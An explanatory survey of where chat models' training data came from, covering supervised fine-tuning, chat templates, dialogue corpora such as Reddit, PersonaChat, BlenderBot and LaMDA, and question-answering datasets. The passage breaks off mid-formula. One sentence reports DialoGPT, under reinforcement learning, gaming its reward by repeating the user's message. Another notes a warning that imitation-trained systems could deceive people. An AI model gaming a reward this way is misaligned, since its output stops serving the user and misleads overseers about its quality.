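# Where the training data of chat models came from: dialogue corpora, question answering, instructions, human preferences and model-written text

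## What chat training data consists of and how it is inherited

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that replies to messages. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous amount of general text, much of it from the web, to produce a *base model*. They then train the base model further, in a stage called *post-training*, on smaller, purpose-built collections of conversations, questions with answers, instructions, judgements about which of two replies is better, and problems with known solutions.

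*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) follows the sources of 83 widely used post-training datasets and reports that new datasets mostly recycle, rewrite or merge older ones. The form of a chat model's reply today may therefore come from an exercise somebody wrote for a reading test ten years ago, or from the way a competitor's model tends to reply.

### Why a base model does not answer

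A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Manning's *Definitions & background*, a textbook chapter, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

$$p_\theta(x_1)\; \times\; p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\; \times\; p_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\; \times\; \cdots$$

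Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining changes them to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. To produce text, the software draws a token according to the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

That procedure does not specifically train a model to follow a question with an answer. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, since a question on a quiz sheet is most likely to be followed by another question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributes the failings of its base model GPT-3 to this difference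 between predicting internet text and doing the task a user wants. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

Users can partly get around this by writing a prompt that looks like a document in which the answer comes next, such as several solved examples followed by an unsolved one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the same model after post-training. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, and 71% of the time even when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples.

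OpenAI suggested at the time that post-training "unlocks" abilities the base model already has. It reasoned that post-training used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, which was too little to teach much that was new. That argument is much weaker now, at least for computing. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that put post-training and reinforcement learning at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

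### Supervised fine-tuning and the mask

The simplest kind of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts together with good answers, called *demonstrations*, and carry on with next-token training on those. The quantity that training tries to make small, the *loss*, is

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 on the assistant's tokens and 0 on all others. If the model gave an assistant token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The user's words still count as context for the prediction, but the model gets no credit or penalty for predicting them. With $m_t$ set to 1 everywhere, the formula turns back into the pretraining loss. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, used the masked form when they trained models on twelve public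 instruction datasets.

When a conversation has several assistant turns, some developers train the model to imitate all of them. Others train it to imitate only the last one and use the earlier replies just as context. The RLHF Book lists both as common practice.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking the prompt: predicting the user's words wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. It is less clear whether an all-or-nothing mask is the best setting. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 combinations of prompt and answer token weights between 0 and 1 on each of 15 pairings of a model with a dataset. The standard mask never gave the best average score. The best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average, though the gain ranged from under 1% to about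 20%. Some of that gain must come from selection, because the best of the 35 settings was picked using the same tests that compared it with the standard mask. Training on the prompts alone also often improved instruction following over the base model.

Prompts do teach a model something, but most developers mask them during training, so the model learns to imitate only the answers. The prompts still determine which situations it learns to respond to. Reusing an old dataset's prompts therefore passes on its range of situations, whereas reusing its answers trains the new model to imitate whoever wrote them.

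### The chat template

To apply the mask, the training software needs to find the boundaries between speakers, which a plain string of tokens doesn't show. A *chat template*, a fixed pattern for turning a list of messages into one sequence, marks these boundaries with special tokens that never occur in ordinary text. In OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, each message has an opening marker, the name of a role, the text and a closing marker. The usual roles are *system*, for standing instructions such as the date or a required style; *user*, for the person; and *assistant*, for the model. Newer templates have additional roles. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation includes one for the results of software tools, and XTuner's *Chat Template Description* lists a separate developer role in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

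A chat model still works by continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant message, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead. A model that has learned to produce the closing marker also stops in the right place. The RLHF Book describes an exercise in which a base model of about one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and then stops.

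Even two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, expect different template markers, and according to Hugging Face, using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. But nearly any data can be put into a template, which matters more for the history of the data. Wang and colleagues put all twelve of their datasets into one chat format, including old language benchmarks that had never been conversations.

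### One request as four records

Suppose a user asks how many minutes there are in three hours. Post-training data can hold that request in four forms.

| Record | What it contains | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The question, a reply of 180 minutes, a follow-up about three and a half hours, a reply of 210 | SFT raises the probability of the assistant's replies, given everything before them |
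| Instruction with its answer | The question and the sentence "Three hours is 180 minutes." | SFT raises the probability of that one answer |
| Comparison | The question, a preferred answer ("180, since each hour has 60") and a rejected one ("About 200") | A reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and reinforcement learning steers the chat model towards high scores; direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pair without a reward model |
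| Task with a checker | The question, the value 180 and the name of a checking program | The model writes its own answers, the program tests them, and reinforcement learning makes the passing ones more likely |

A conversation in chat training data is often an instruction record with more turns. Nine of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues used had a single exchange per record.

The checker record contains the least data. For example, *GSM8k Data*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), repackages 7,473 school mathematics problems for training. Each record has the prompt, the known answer and a field that selects the function for checking the model's answer. It includes no reply to imitate, so the training reinforces sentences that the model wrote itself.

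Developers can always convert a more detailed training record into a simpler one by deleting parts of it. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide for users of the training library TRL, includes scripts for this. Removing the rejected answer from a comparison leaves an instruction record, and removing the other answer too leaves only a prompt. Converting in the other direction requires new answers or new judgements. The guide also warns that both answers in a comparison may be bad, since "chosen" only means better than the alternative. A developer who turns comparisons into demonstrations can therefore train a model to imitate the less bad of two poor replies.

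### Four ways to inherit

The simplest way to inherit training data is to copy the text. Wang and colleagues trained their Tülu models on seven existing datasets joined end to end. A lighter form of copying keeps an old benchmark's questions and answers but adds wording around them so that they read as instructions. Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023) lists several collections of this type. Copying carries over everything in the text, including errors and any test questions included by accident.

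Other builders keep the prompts and replace the answers. Alpaca, a dataset from 2023, has 52,002 instructions that OpenAI's model davinci-003 both wrote and answered. A later dataset put the same instructions to GPT-4. The figures that Wang and colleagues report make this close to a controlled experiment on the effect of the answers:

| | Davinci-003's answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 65 tokens | 162 tokens |
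| Win rate of a 13-billion-parameter model after training, against davinci-003 | 21.9% | 63.1% |
| The same model's score on multilingual question answering | 31.1 | 23.5 |

GPT-4 was also the judge, and Wang and colleagues found that its ratings rose with the number of different tokens in a reply, so some of the increase in win rate probably reflects length. Even so, the two models behaved quite differently after training on the same questions, and the second was not better at everything.

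Sometimes a project inherits a procedure without the data. Ouyang and colleagues took their three steps (demonstrations, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning against a reward model) from work in 2019 and 2020 on summarizing text and continuing it in a given style. Their prompts, however, came from OpenAI's customers and from contractors. Learning from human comparisons goes back further, to a 2017 project on simulated robots and Atari games, which had no text for later projects to reuse.

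The last way that chat datasets inherit older data is through a model that developers train on the old data and then use to write new data. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, begins with about a million examples, most of them from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own models. For its reasoning model R1, it drew more than 100,000 starting examples from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and later built a set of about 800,000 with help from a partly trained R1. The old data may not appear in the new dataset, but it shaped the model that wrote the new text. If that model is closed, outsiders cannot look up what data it learned from.

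The routes also mix. Ouyang and colleagues found that users of plain GPT-3 rarely sent it instructions, so contractors had to write the first batch. Customers wrote most of the later prompts while trying out an early InstructGPT, which had already been trained on the contractors' examples.

### When each kind of data arrived

The dates below mark when each kind of data entered published work. Those from 2017 to 2021 come from the related work that Ouyang and colleagues survey, and those from 2024 on come from the training recipes that Lambert dates. Developers of the leading closed models have not released full details of their training, so they may have used some kinds of data earlier. Developers have mostly added new kinds of data to the old ones instead of replacing them, although the proportions have changed. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some of the best open datasets were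 human-written and had around 10,000 examples. According to the RLHF Book, large model-written datasets now work best on most tasks.

| Period | Kind of data |
|---|---|
| 2010s | Conversations from the web and from paid speakers; collections of questions with answers |
| 2017 | Human comparisons, for simulated robots and games |
| 2019–2020 | Human comparisons of written text, mainly summaries |
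| 2020–2021 | Older benchmarks reworded as instructions |
| 2022 | Human-written answers to customers' requests, together with comparisons |
| 2022–2023 | Instructions and conversations from models; comparisons by models (AI feedback) |
| 2024 | Tasks with checkers, as a final stage after demonstrations and comparisons |
| 2025 | Checkable tasks at large scale, with the reasoning traces that models produce on them |
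| 2026 | Specialist models as teachers of a single final model |

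## Conversations collected from the web and from paid speakers

The first large training sets for neural chatbots came from conversations that people had held or scripted for other purposes. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained two chatbots at Google on such conversations. One learned from the logs of typed chats between customers and specialists at an IT helpdesk. Its training set contained 30 million tokens, in threads of about 400 words, and the logs clearly showed who had typed what. The other learned from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, with 62 million sentences (923 million tokens) for training.

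Subtitle files don't name the speakers. Vinyals and Le therefore assumed that every line came from a new speaker, and they used each line both as a reply to the one before it and as the message answered by the one after it. When a film character speaks three lines in a row, this method pairs the character's own lines as message and reply. In *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018), Baheti, Ritter and colleagues trained on 23 million pairs based on the same assumption, though they noted that it often fails. They tested on a much smaller film corpus that labels its speakers.

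Vinyals and Le used recurrent neural networks, which read the message one token at a time and then produce the reply one token at a time. They compared these with n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. Their measure was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

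where $N$ is the number of tokens. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. The helpdesk network reached 8, against 18 for the n-gram model. On the subtitles the figures were 17 and 28.

Even badly paired text taught the networks something, including much of the manner of the people who had produced it. The helpdesk chatbot asked which operating system the user had, offered to take remote control of the machine and finished by asking if there was anything else. The subtitle chatbot said its name was Julia and that it was born in 1977. It told a tester it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did.

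Vinyals and Le wrote that their model was optimizing the "wrong objective function". People talk to get something across over many turns, but the model was trained only to predict the next line. In the following years, chatbot builders changed the training text before they changed the objective.

The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues released the same year, also came from technical support, in this case public chat rooms for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Because many people typed there at once, Lowe and colleagues had to separate out the two-person conversations, largely by looking for messages that opened with somebody's username. They extracted nearly a million conversations.

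### Reply trees

Discussion sites solve the pairing problem because they record which message answers which. A post and its replies form a tree, and any path down the tree reads like a conversation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, took every path from a first post to a last reply on Reddit between 2005 and 2017. Filtering left 147 million exchanges, or 1.8 billion words, which they used to further train GPT-2, OpenAI's general language model at the time. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, did much the same with public social media for Google's chatbot Meena. They treated each message as a reply and up to seven earlier messages on its path as the context.

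| Training text | Size | Rule for deciding what answers what |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk log | 30 million tokens | The log marks the turns |
| OpenSubtitles | 62 million sentences | Each line answers the last |
| Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus | Nearly 1 million conversations | Usernames at the start of messages |
| DialoGPT's Reddit set | 147 million exchanges | Each path from first post to last reply |
| Meena's set | 867 million context–reply pairs, 40 billion words | Each message with up to seven before it |

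Both teams discarded a good deal of the data they collected. Meena's filters removed messages that contained a web address, repeated the message they replied to, came from a username containing "bot", appeared more than 100 times, or were marked as potentially offensive by a commercial classifier. Removing a message also removed every reply beneath it. DialoGPT's filters were similar, with a large blocklist of offensive phrases and a ban on whole sections of Reddit.

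### Dull, inconsistent and toxic replies

A message in a conversation has far more good replies than a sentence has good translations. Suppose that people answer a certain question with "I don't know" 2% of the time, and that the other 98% is spread over thousands of specific answers, none of them more common than 0.1%. A program that picks the most probable reply will choose "I don't know". Baheti and colleagues used an example from the subtitles to show a similar effect within sentences, where the model gives common function words higher probabilities than words that carry the topic. A search for the most probable sentence therefore tends to produce phrases that would fit almost anywhere.

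The method of choosing a reply thus accounts for part of the problem. Adiwardana and colleagues asked one trained model why it liked the ocean. *Beam search*, which extends the few most probable partial replies at each step, returned a list of near-copies such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling from the same model produced replies about snorkelling, huge waves and the smell of the beach. Meena's software drew 20 random samples and sent the most probable one.

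Zhang and colleagues worked on DialoGPT's dullness from both ends. They removed about 1% of the training data because the replies consisted almost entirely of very common three-word sequences. Then, when the chatbot had to answer, they sampled 16 replies and ranked them by how well a second model could work backwards from the reply to the message. Bayes' rule shows why this helps. With $S$ for the message and $T$ for the reply,

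$$p(S \mid T) = \frac{p(T \mid S)\, p(S)}{p(T)}$$

The message is the same for every candidate, so $p(S)$ doesn't affect the ranking. A reply scores well if it is likely after this message and rare in general. "I don't know" scores badly because it could follow nearly anything. Zhang and colleagues also tried to train the chatbot directly on this score with reinforcement learning. The chatbot learned to repeat the user's message, which makes the message very easy to recover.

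Human raters also score bland replies highly if they are asked only whether the replies make sense. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT. The researchers therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation, and averaged the two percentages. On this average, GenericBot scored 35% and DialoGPT 51%. In free conversation, the basic version of Meena scored 72%, a version with better filtering and sampling 79%, and people talking to each other 86%.

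The model's claims to be both a lawyer and a doctor have a different cause. Among the ten sampled replies about the ocean, one speaker had moved to Hawaii, another came from the Pacific Northwest, a third grew up in the desert and a fourth lived in California. Each reply would be a plausible imitation of a person. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* that training on film dialogue or social media produces a model averaged over many speakers, and the training objective doesn't make it stay with one of them.

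Models inherit toxicity more directly from their training data. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, ran a classifier for unsafe language over replies to Reddit threads. It flagged 18.5% of the human replies and 17.8% of those from a model trained on Reddit. In conversations between paid strangers, who were much politer, it flagged 3.8% of the human replies but 12.1% of the model's, because the model had learned from Reddit. DialoGPT also produced some toxic replies despite its blocklist, so Zhang and colleagues released the model without the code for generating replies.

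### Paying two people to talk

Reddit conversations lacked a consistent personality, and filtering out offensive threads could not add one. From 2018, researchers at Facebook AI Research, some of them with university colleagues, paid crowdworkers to hold conversations that had this and other qualities missing from text collected from the web.

For PersonaChat, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues had workers invent 1,155 characters and describe them in short sentences, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". They then paired up other workers, gave each a character and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. Early on, people talked too much about their own character, so the researchers added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. Messages could have at most 15 words, and the software rejected any that copied the character description. In one conversation, a parent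 of four is about to watch *Game of Thrones* with the children, and the other speaker, who has no children, mentions having little time for television. The character descriptions give a model facts to keep its replies consistent with. To test models, the researchers borrowed a task from the Ubuntu corpus, in which the model must pick the real next message from among decoys.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) collected conversations that draw on knowledge, between two speakers with different roles. The "apprentice" played a curious learner. The "wizard" played an expert who, before each reply, saw Wikipedia passages that a search program had found for the conversation. The wizard selected the one sentence that the reply would draw on, or an option for none, and then wrote the reply, with instructions not to parrot the source. The 1,365 topics included commuting, Gouda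 cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Because the dataset stores the chosen sentence with the reply, a model can learn both to find a fact and to use it in conversation. The plan from the start was for a model to replace the wizard while a person still played the apprentice.

EmpatheticDialogues also gives its two speakers different roles. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, had each worker pick an emotion from a short list and describe, in one to three sentences, a time they had felt it. There were 32 emotions in all, and the software steered workers towards those that were underrepresented. The worker then told the story to a partner, who saw neither the label nor the description and had to respond from the conversation alone. In one example, the speaker announces a promotion after a long effort, and the listener offers congratulations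 and calls it quite an accomplishment. Models trained on the data generate the listener's replies.

The project hired 810 workers. The median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61, so the busier half must account for more than nine-tenths of the speaking roles in the conversations. A model trained on this dataset therefore learns to express sympathy largely from a few hundred paid American workers.

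The last of the four was Blended Skill Talk. Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Put it All Together*, were worried that a model trained on separate skills would keep them separate, chatting about itself whenever it was given a character description and reciting facts whenever it was given a topic. They asked workers to be knowledgeable, empathetic or personal as the conversation required. One speaker in each pair, the "guided" one, also saw three suggested replies, one from each of three models trained on the earlier datasets, and could use, edit or ignore them. Guided speakers used a suggestion in 20.5% of their messages.

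These models picked the suggestions from messages in their training data rather than writing them, so a guided speaker usually saw a sentence that another worker had typed for one of the earlier projects. The character descriptions and opening lines also came from those projects. Blended Skill Talk therefore combines new conversation with text reused from its three predecessors.

| Dataset | The two speakers | Size |
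|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | Strangers, each playing an assigned character | 10,907 conversations, 162,064 messages |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | An expert with Wikipedia passages and a curious learner | 22,311 conversations, 201,999 messages |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Someone with a story and a listener | 24,850 conversations of 4.31 messages on average |
| Blended Skill Talk | One speaker with suggested replies and one without | 6,808 conversations, about 76,000 messages |

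### BlenderBot: a billion comments, then tens of thousands of conversations

Facebook's BlenderBot combined the two kinds of data. Roller and colleagues first trained models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each with the thread leading up to it. They then fine-tuned the models on the four commissioned datasets, including PersonaChat in an extended version. They did this because Reddit threads are group discussions and still noisy after filtering, while the small datasets contain two people talking in the way a chatbot should.

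For the main test, human judges saw two whole conversations side by side, one with BlenderBot and one from Meena's published logs. They said which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation and which sounded more human. The version with 2.7 billion parameters won 75 to 25 on the first question and 65 to 35 on the second. But the training data was only part of the reason, as the results for other versions of the same size show:

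| Version of BlenderBot | Preferred for a long conversation, against Meena | Sounded more human, against Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 53 to 47 | 56 to 44 |
| Reddit and the four datasets, no minimum reply length | 50 to 50 | 46 to 54 |
| Reddit and the four datasets, replies of at least 20 tokens | 75 to 25 | 65 to 35 |

Without the rule that stopped the model from ending a reply early, the fine-tuned chatbot only tied with Meena on the first question and was slightly behind on the second. Beam search favours short replies, and judges see short replies as a lack of interest. The commissioned data and the length rule worked well together, and neither alone explains the whole 75%.

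Fine-tuning a small model on the four datasets cut the share of its replies flagged by the safety classifier from 17.8% to 9.5% on Reddit threads, and from 12.1% to 1.6% in the paid conversations. The workers had been told not to use toxic language, and the model's replies came to reflect this.

BlenderBot also seems to have picked up the small talk of its training conversations, in which strangers had to get to know each other in a dozen short messages. In 100 conversations with crowdworkers, it used the phrase "have any hobbies" 34 times, while the phrase never appeared in a comparable set of human messages. Roller and colleagues suspected that PersonaChat's successor had caused another habit, changing the subject before a conversation could go deep. The chatbot would also claim to own a dog if the user had one. Judges preferred BlenderBot's conversations to those between two people 49%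 of the time, but Roller and colleagues didn't believe this meant they had nearly solved the problem of open-ended conversation. The test conversations started from "Hi!" and could be as short as 14 turns, which is too short for repeated questions about hobbies to become boring.

### LaMDA: ratings take over from likelihood

Google's LaMDA changed the data at both stages of training. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) pretrained the model on 1.12 billion dialogues from public forums and almost 3 billion other documents. These came to 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times as much text as Meena had. The forums supplied half of the mixture. The rest was general web pages, Wikipedia and pages about programming, which they included so that the model could also do things like write code. DialoGPT had been a general model further trained on chat, and Meena and BlenderBot had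 learned from conversation alone, while LaMDA was a general language model with conversations mixed into its pretraining data.

The second stage used less than 0.001% as much data as pretraining, and most of it consisted of judgements. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, for a total of 121,000 turns. (A summary table in the same paper gives 61,000, possibly counting only the model's turns.) Five other workers then judged whether each of the model's replies was sensible, if so whether it was also specific, and if it was both, whether it was interesting. A reply received a label if at least three of the five said yes.

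A second set of 8,000 conversations (48,000 turns) dealt with safety. Workers chatted normally, raised sensitive topics or deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, and raters checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. The third set dealt with factual grounding. In 4,000 conversations (40,000 turns), workers looked up the model's factual claims with a search tool, recorded their queries and rewrote the replies to fit what they had found. LaMDA learned to imitate the whole procedure, including the queries. A further 9,000 turns had labels for whether the model had followed the procedure correctly.

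Thoppilan and colleagues used the quality and safety ratings to train LaMDA to grade replies as well as write them. A grading example consists of the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality and a 1 or a 0, and only that final number counts towards the loss. When a user writes something, LaMDA produces several candidate replies and grades them. The software drops the ones with a poor safety grade and sends the one with the highest value of

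$$3\,p(\text{sensible}) + p(\text{specific}) + p(\text{interesting})$$

Meena had also sampled several replies, but it picked the most likely one, whereas LaMDA picks by a prediction of what raters would think. This addressed the complaint about the wrong objective made seven years earlier. Thoppilan and colleagues also ran the grader over 2.5 million turns of forum dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 it graded as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the model to produce replies like those.

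The results show the effect of this stage separately from that of size. All figures are percentages of replies, and the last column covers only replies that make claims about the world.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Supported by a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pretraining only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 137 billion, pretraining only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
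| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Making the untuned model nearly seventy times larger added 3 to 5 points on every measure except support from sources, where it added 13. Fine-tuning the large model added 12 points for sensible replies, 29 for specific ones, 10 for interesting ones, 7 for safety and 15 for support from sources. The small fine-tuned model beat the large untuned one on everything except support from sources, where having learned more facts presumably helps. Among the fine-tuned models, the larger still scored 10 points higher for sensible replies and 20 points higher for support from sources.

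These figures also bear on a suggestion by Adiwardana and colleagues that better prediction alone might bring a chatbot to the human level. They based it on Meena, where perplexity predicted the average of sensibleness and specificity very closely across versions. LaMDA was tested on their benchmark. The untuned 137-billion-parameter model averaged 65 on the two measures and the fine-tuned one about 86, while Adiwardana and colleagues had estimated 82 for people on the same prompts. The raters were different, so small gaps mean little, but this is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the two versions of LaMDA, which came from the fine-tuning.

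Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers who wrote the human replies had little training and no incentive to be interesting, so "human level" was not a high standard here. Meena's benchmark reused some questions that Vinyals and Le had put to their subtitle chatbot, and the conversations used to test LaMDA's use of sources came from the earlier Wizard of Wikipedia.

Later chat models were built with many of the same methods. They were still trained on conversations of several turns, and ChatGPT's paid trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of dialogues. People also still rated single replies, for instance by judging whether DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had broken particular rules. But developers no longer aimed to imitate casual human chat. LaMDA's fact-checkers had still accepted claims such as "I baked three cakes last week" because the model was improvising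 a character, although Thoppilan and colleagues warned that a system that learns by imitating people could end up deceiving them. An assistant needs to answer questions, and developers could find examples of this in text that researchers had collected to test whether machines could read.

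## Question-answering corpora as training data

A machine reading test gives a program a passage and a question, then compares the program's answer with a person's. From about 2016, researchers collected hundreds of thousands of questions to train and compare programs on such tests. These datasets contain many examples of questions followed directly by answers, which a base model lacks. Their builders also restricted the answers, mostly to make scoring easy.

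### Questions written with the passage in view

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) from 536 articles, sampled from the 10,000 top-ranked articles on English Wikipedia. They showed the articles' paragraphs to crowdworkers, who had about four minutes per paragraph to type up to five questions and highlight the shortest piece of text that answered each. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. For example, given a paragraph explaining that precipitation falls under gravity, a worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity".

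Highlighting makes answers easy to score by counting shared words. The usual measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the machine's words that are in the reference answer and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the machine produced. The answer "gravity" scores 1. "It falls because of gravity" has $P = 1/5$ and $R = 1$, so it scores only 0.33. A system built to do well on SQuAD has every reason not to answer in sentences.

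The workers also knew the answer before they wrote the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and asked for original wording, but Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues say in *Natural Questions* that workers still often borrowed phrases from the paragraph. A program can then find many answers by matching words. Other researchers showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage easily misled systems trained on SQuAD. In 2018, SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer, which made up a third of the total. Kwiatkowski and colleagues thought these were too easy to spot because workers had written them to be unanswerable.

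### Questions from people who wanted to know

Kwiatkowski and colleagues built Natural Questions from queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short period, keeping those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator decided whether the query was a reasonable question, marked the part of the page that answered it (usually a paragraph), and marked a short answer inside that part if there was one. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about the actor's looks and talents, and the short answer is "jet-black".

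People who use a search engine don't know what the page contains, and the resulting data is much messier than SQuAD. Annotators rejected 14% of the queries as ambiguous, incomprehensible, opinion-seeking, based on a false assumption or otherwise not a clear request for facts. They found no usable answer on the page for another 37%. The remaining 49% received a long answer, and 36% of all queries also received a short one.

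For Microsoft's *MS MARCO* (2016), Bajaj, Campos and colleagues sampled about a million questions from Bing's search logs and had human editors write answers using around ten web passages per question. A different editor later rewrote some answers, for instance if they were copied too closely or made no sense without the question. For the query "tablespoon in cup", "16" became "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." The rewritten answers had to make sense when read aloud, since Bajaj and colleagues had voice assistants in mind. They are the closest thing in these datasets to a chat model's reply. Still, *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) reports that for 67.2% of the queries in an early version, the answer could be copied directly from the web documents.

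### Questions in sequence, and questions that need an explanation

Reddy, Chen and Manning's *CoQA* was one of two datasets from 2018 that put the questions into conversations. One worker asked questions about a passage and another answered them, with the passage visible to both. In a conversation about a story in which Jessica is turning 80, the questioner asks who had a birthday, how old she would be and whether she planned to have visitors, and then just "How many?" and "Who?" The other worker highlighted the evidence in the passage and edited it into a natural answer, such as "Three". About 70% of a sample of questions depended on earlier parts of the conversation.

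In *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) hid the text from the questioner. A "student" saw the heading of a Wikipedia section and the article's opening paragraph, and asked questions to learn what was in the section. A "teacher" answered by selecting up to 30 tokens from the section, and could signal whether the topic was worth pursuing. One student learned that Daffy Duck first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*, asked if he was the star, and was told he was barely more than a bit player. When the student asked who the star was, the teacher had to mark it as having no answer.

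In QuAC, 20.2% of questions have no answer, compared with 1.3% in CoQA. QuAC's answers are also about five times as long. The review *Conversational Machine Comprehension* (2020) attributes their length to the open-ended questions people ask about a text they can't see.

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) has much longer answers. It pairs 272,000 questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum with the highest-voted answer to each. In one example, a user asks how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems and gets a 327-word reply. "Why" questions make up 45% of ELI5, compared with under 2% of MS MARCO.

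Fan and colleagues also assembled a document of web extracts for every question, for a model to base its answer on. In a sample of 500, the document contained the full answer only 65% of the time. In the rest, a model that imitates the Reddit reply learns to state things that the document doesn't support. OpenAI later took the questions for WebGPT, a model that searches the web, from ELI5.

| Dataset | Who asks | What counts as an answer | Questions | Average answer |
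|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A worker reading the passage | A highlighted phrase | 107,785 | About 3 words |
| Natural Questions | Google users | A marked paragraph, and a phrase or yes/no if possible | About 323,000 | About 2 tokens (short answers) |
| MS MARCO | Bing users | Text by an editor | 1,010,916 | About 14 words |
| CoQA | A worker reading the passage | An edited phrase | 127,000 | 2.7 words |
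| QuAC | A worker who can't see the passage | A highlighted phrase | 98,407 | 14.6 tokens |
| ELI5 | Reddit users | Another user's post | 272,000 | 131 words |

### Ten tasks as questions

The format of these records proved more widely useful than their content. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) argued that other language tasks can also be written as questions about a context. They rewrote ten existing datasets as triples of question, context and answer to form a benchmark, decaNLP, and trained a single network on all ten.

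Sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a film review is favourable, is one example of the conversion. An ordinary classifier takes a sentence and outputs a class number, whose meaning the programmer decides. In decaNLP, the review is the context, the question is whether it is positive or negative, and the answer for a favourable review is the word "positive". For translation, the context is an English sentence, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" and the answer is the German sentence. Only the answer's words count towards the loss, as in supervised fine-tuning with a masked prompt.

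For each word of the answer, the network mixes three probability distributions:

$$p(w) = \gamma\, p_v(w) + (1-\gamma)\big[\lambda\, p_c(w) + (1-\lambda)\, p_q(w)\big]$$

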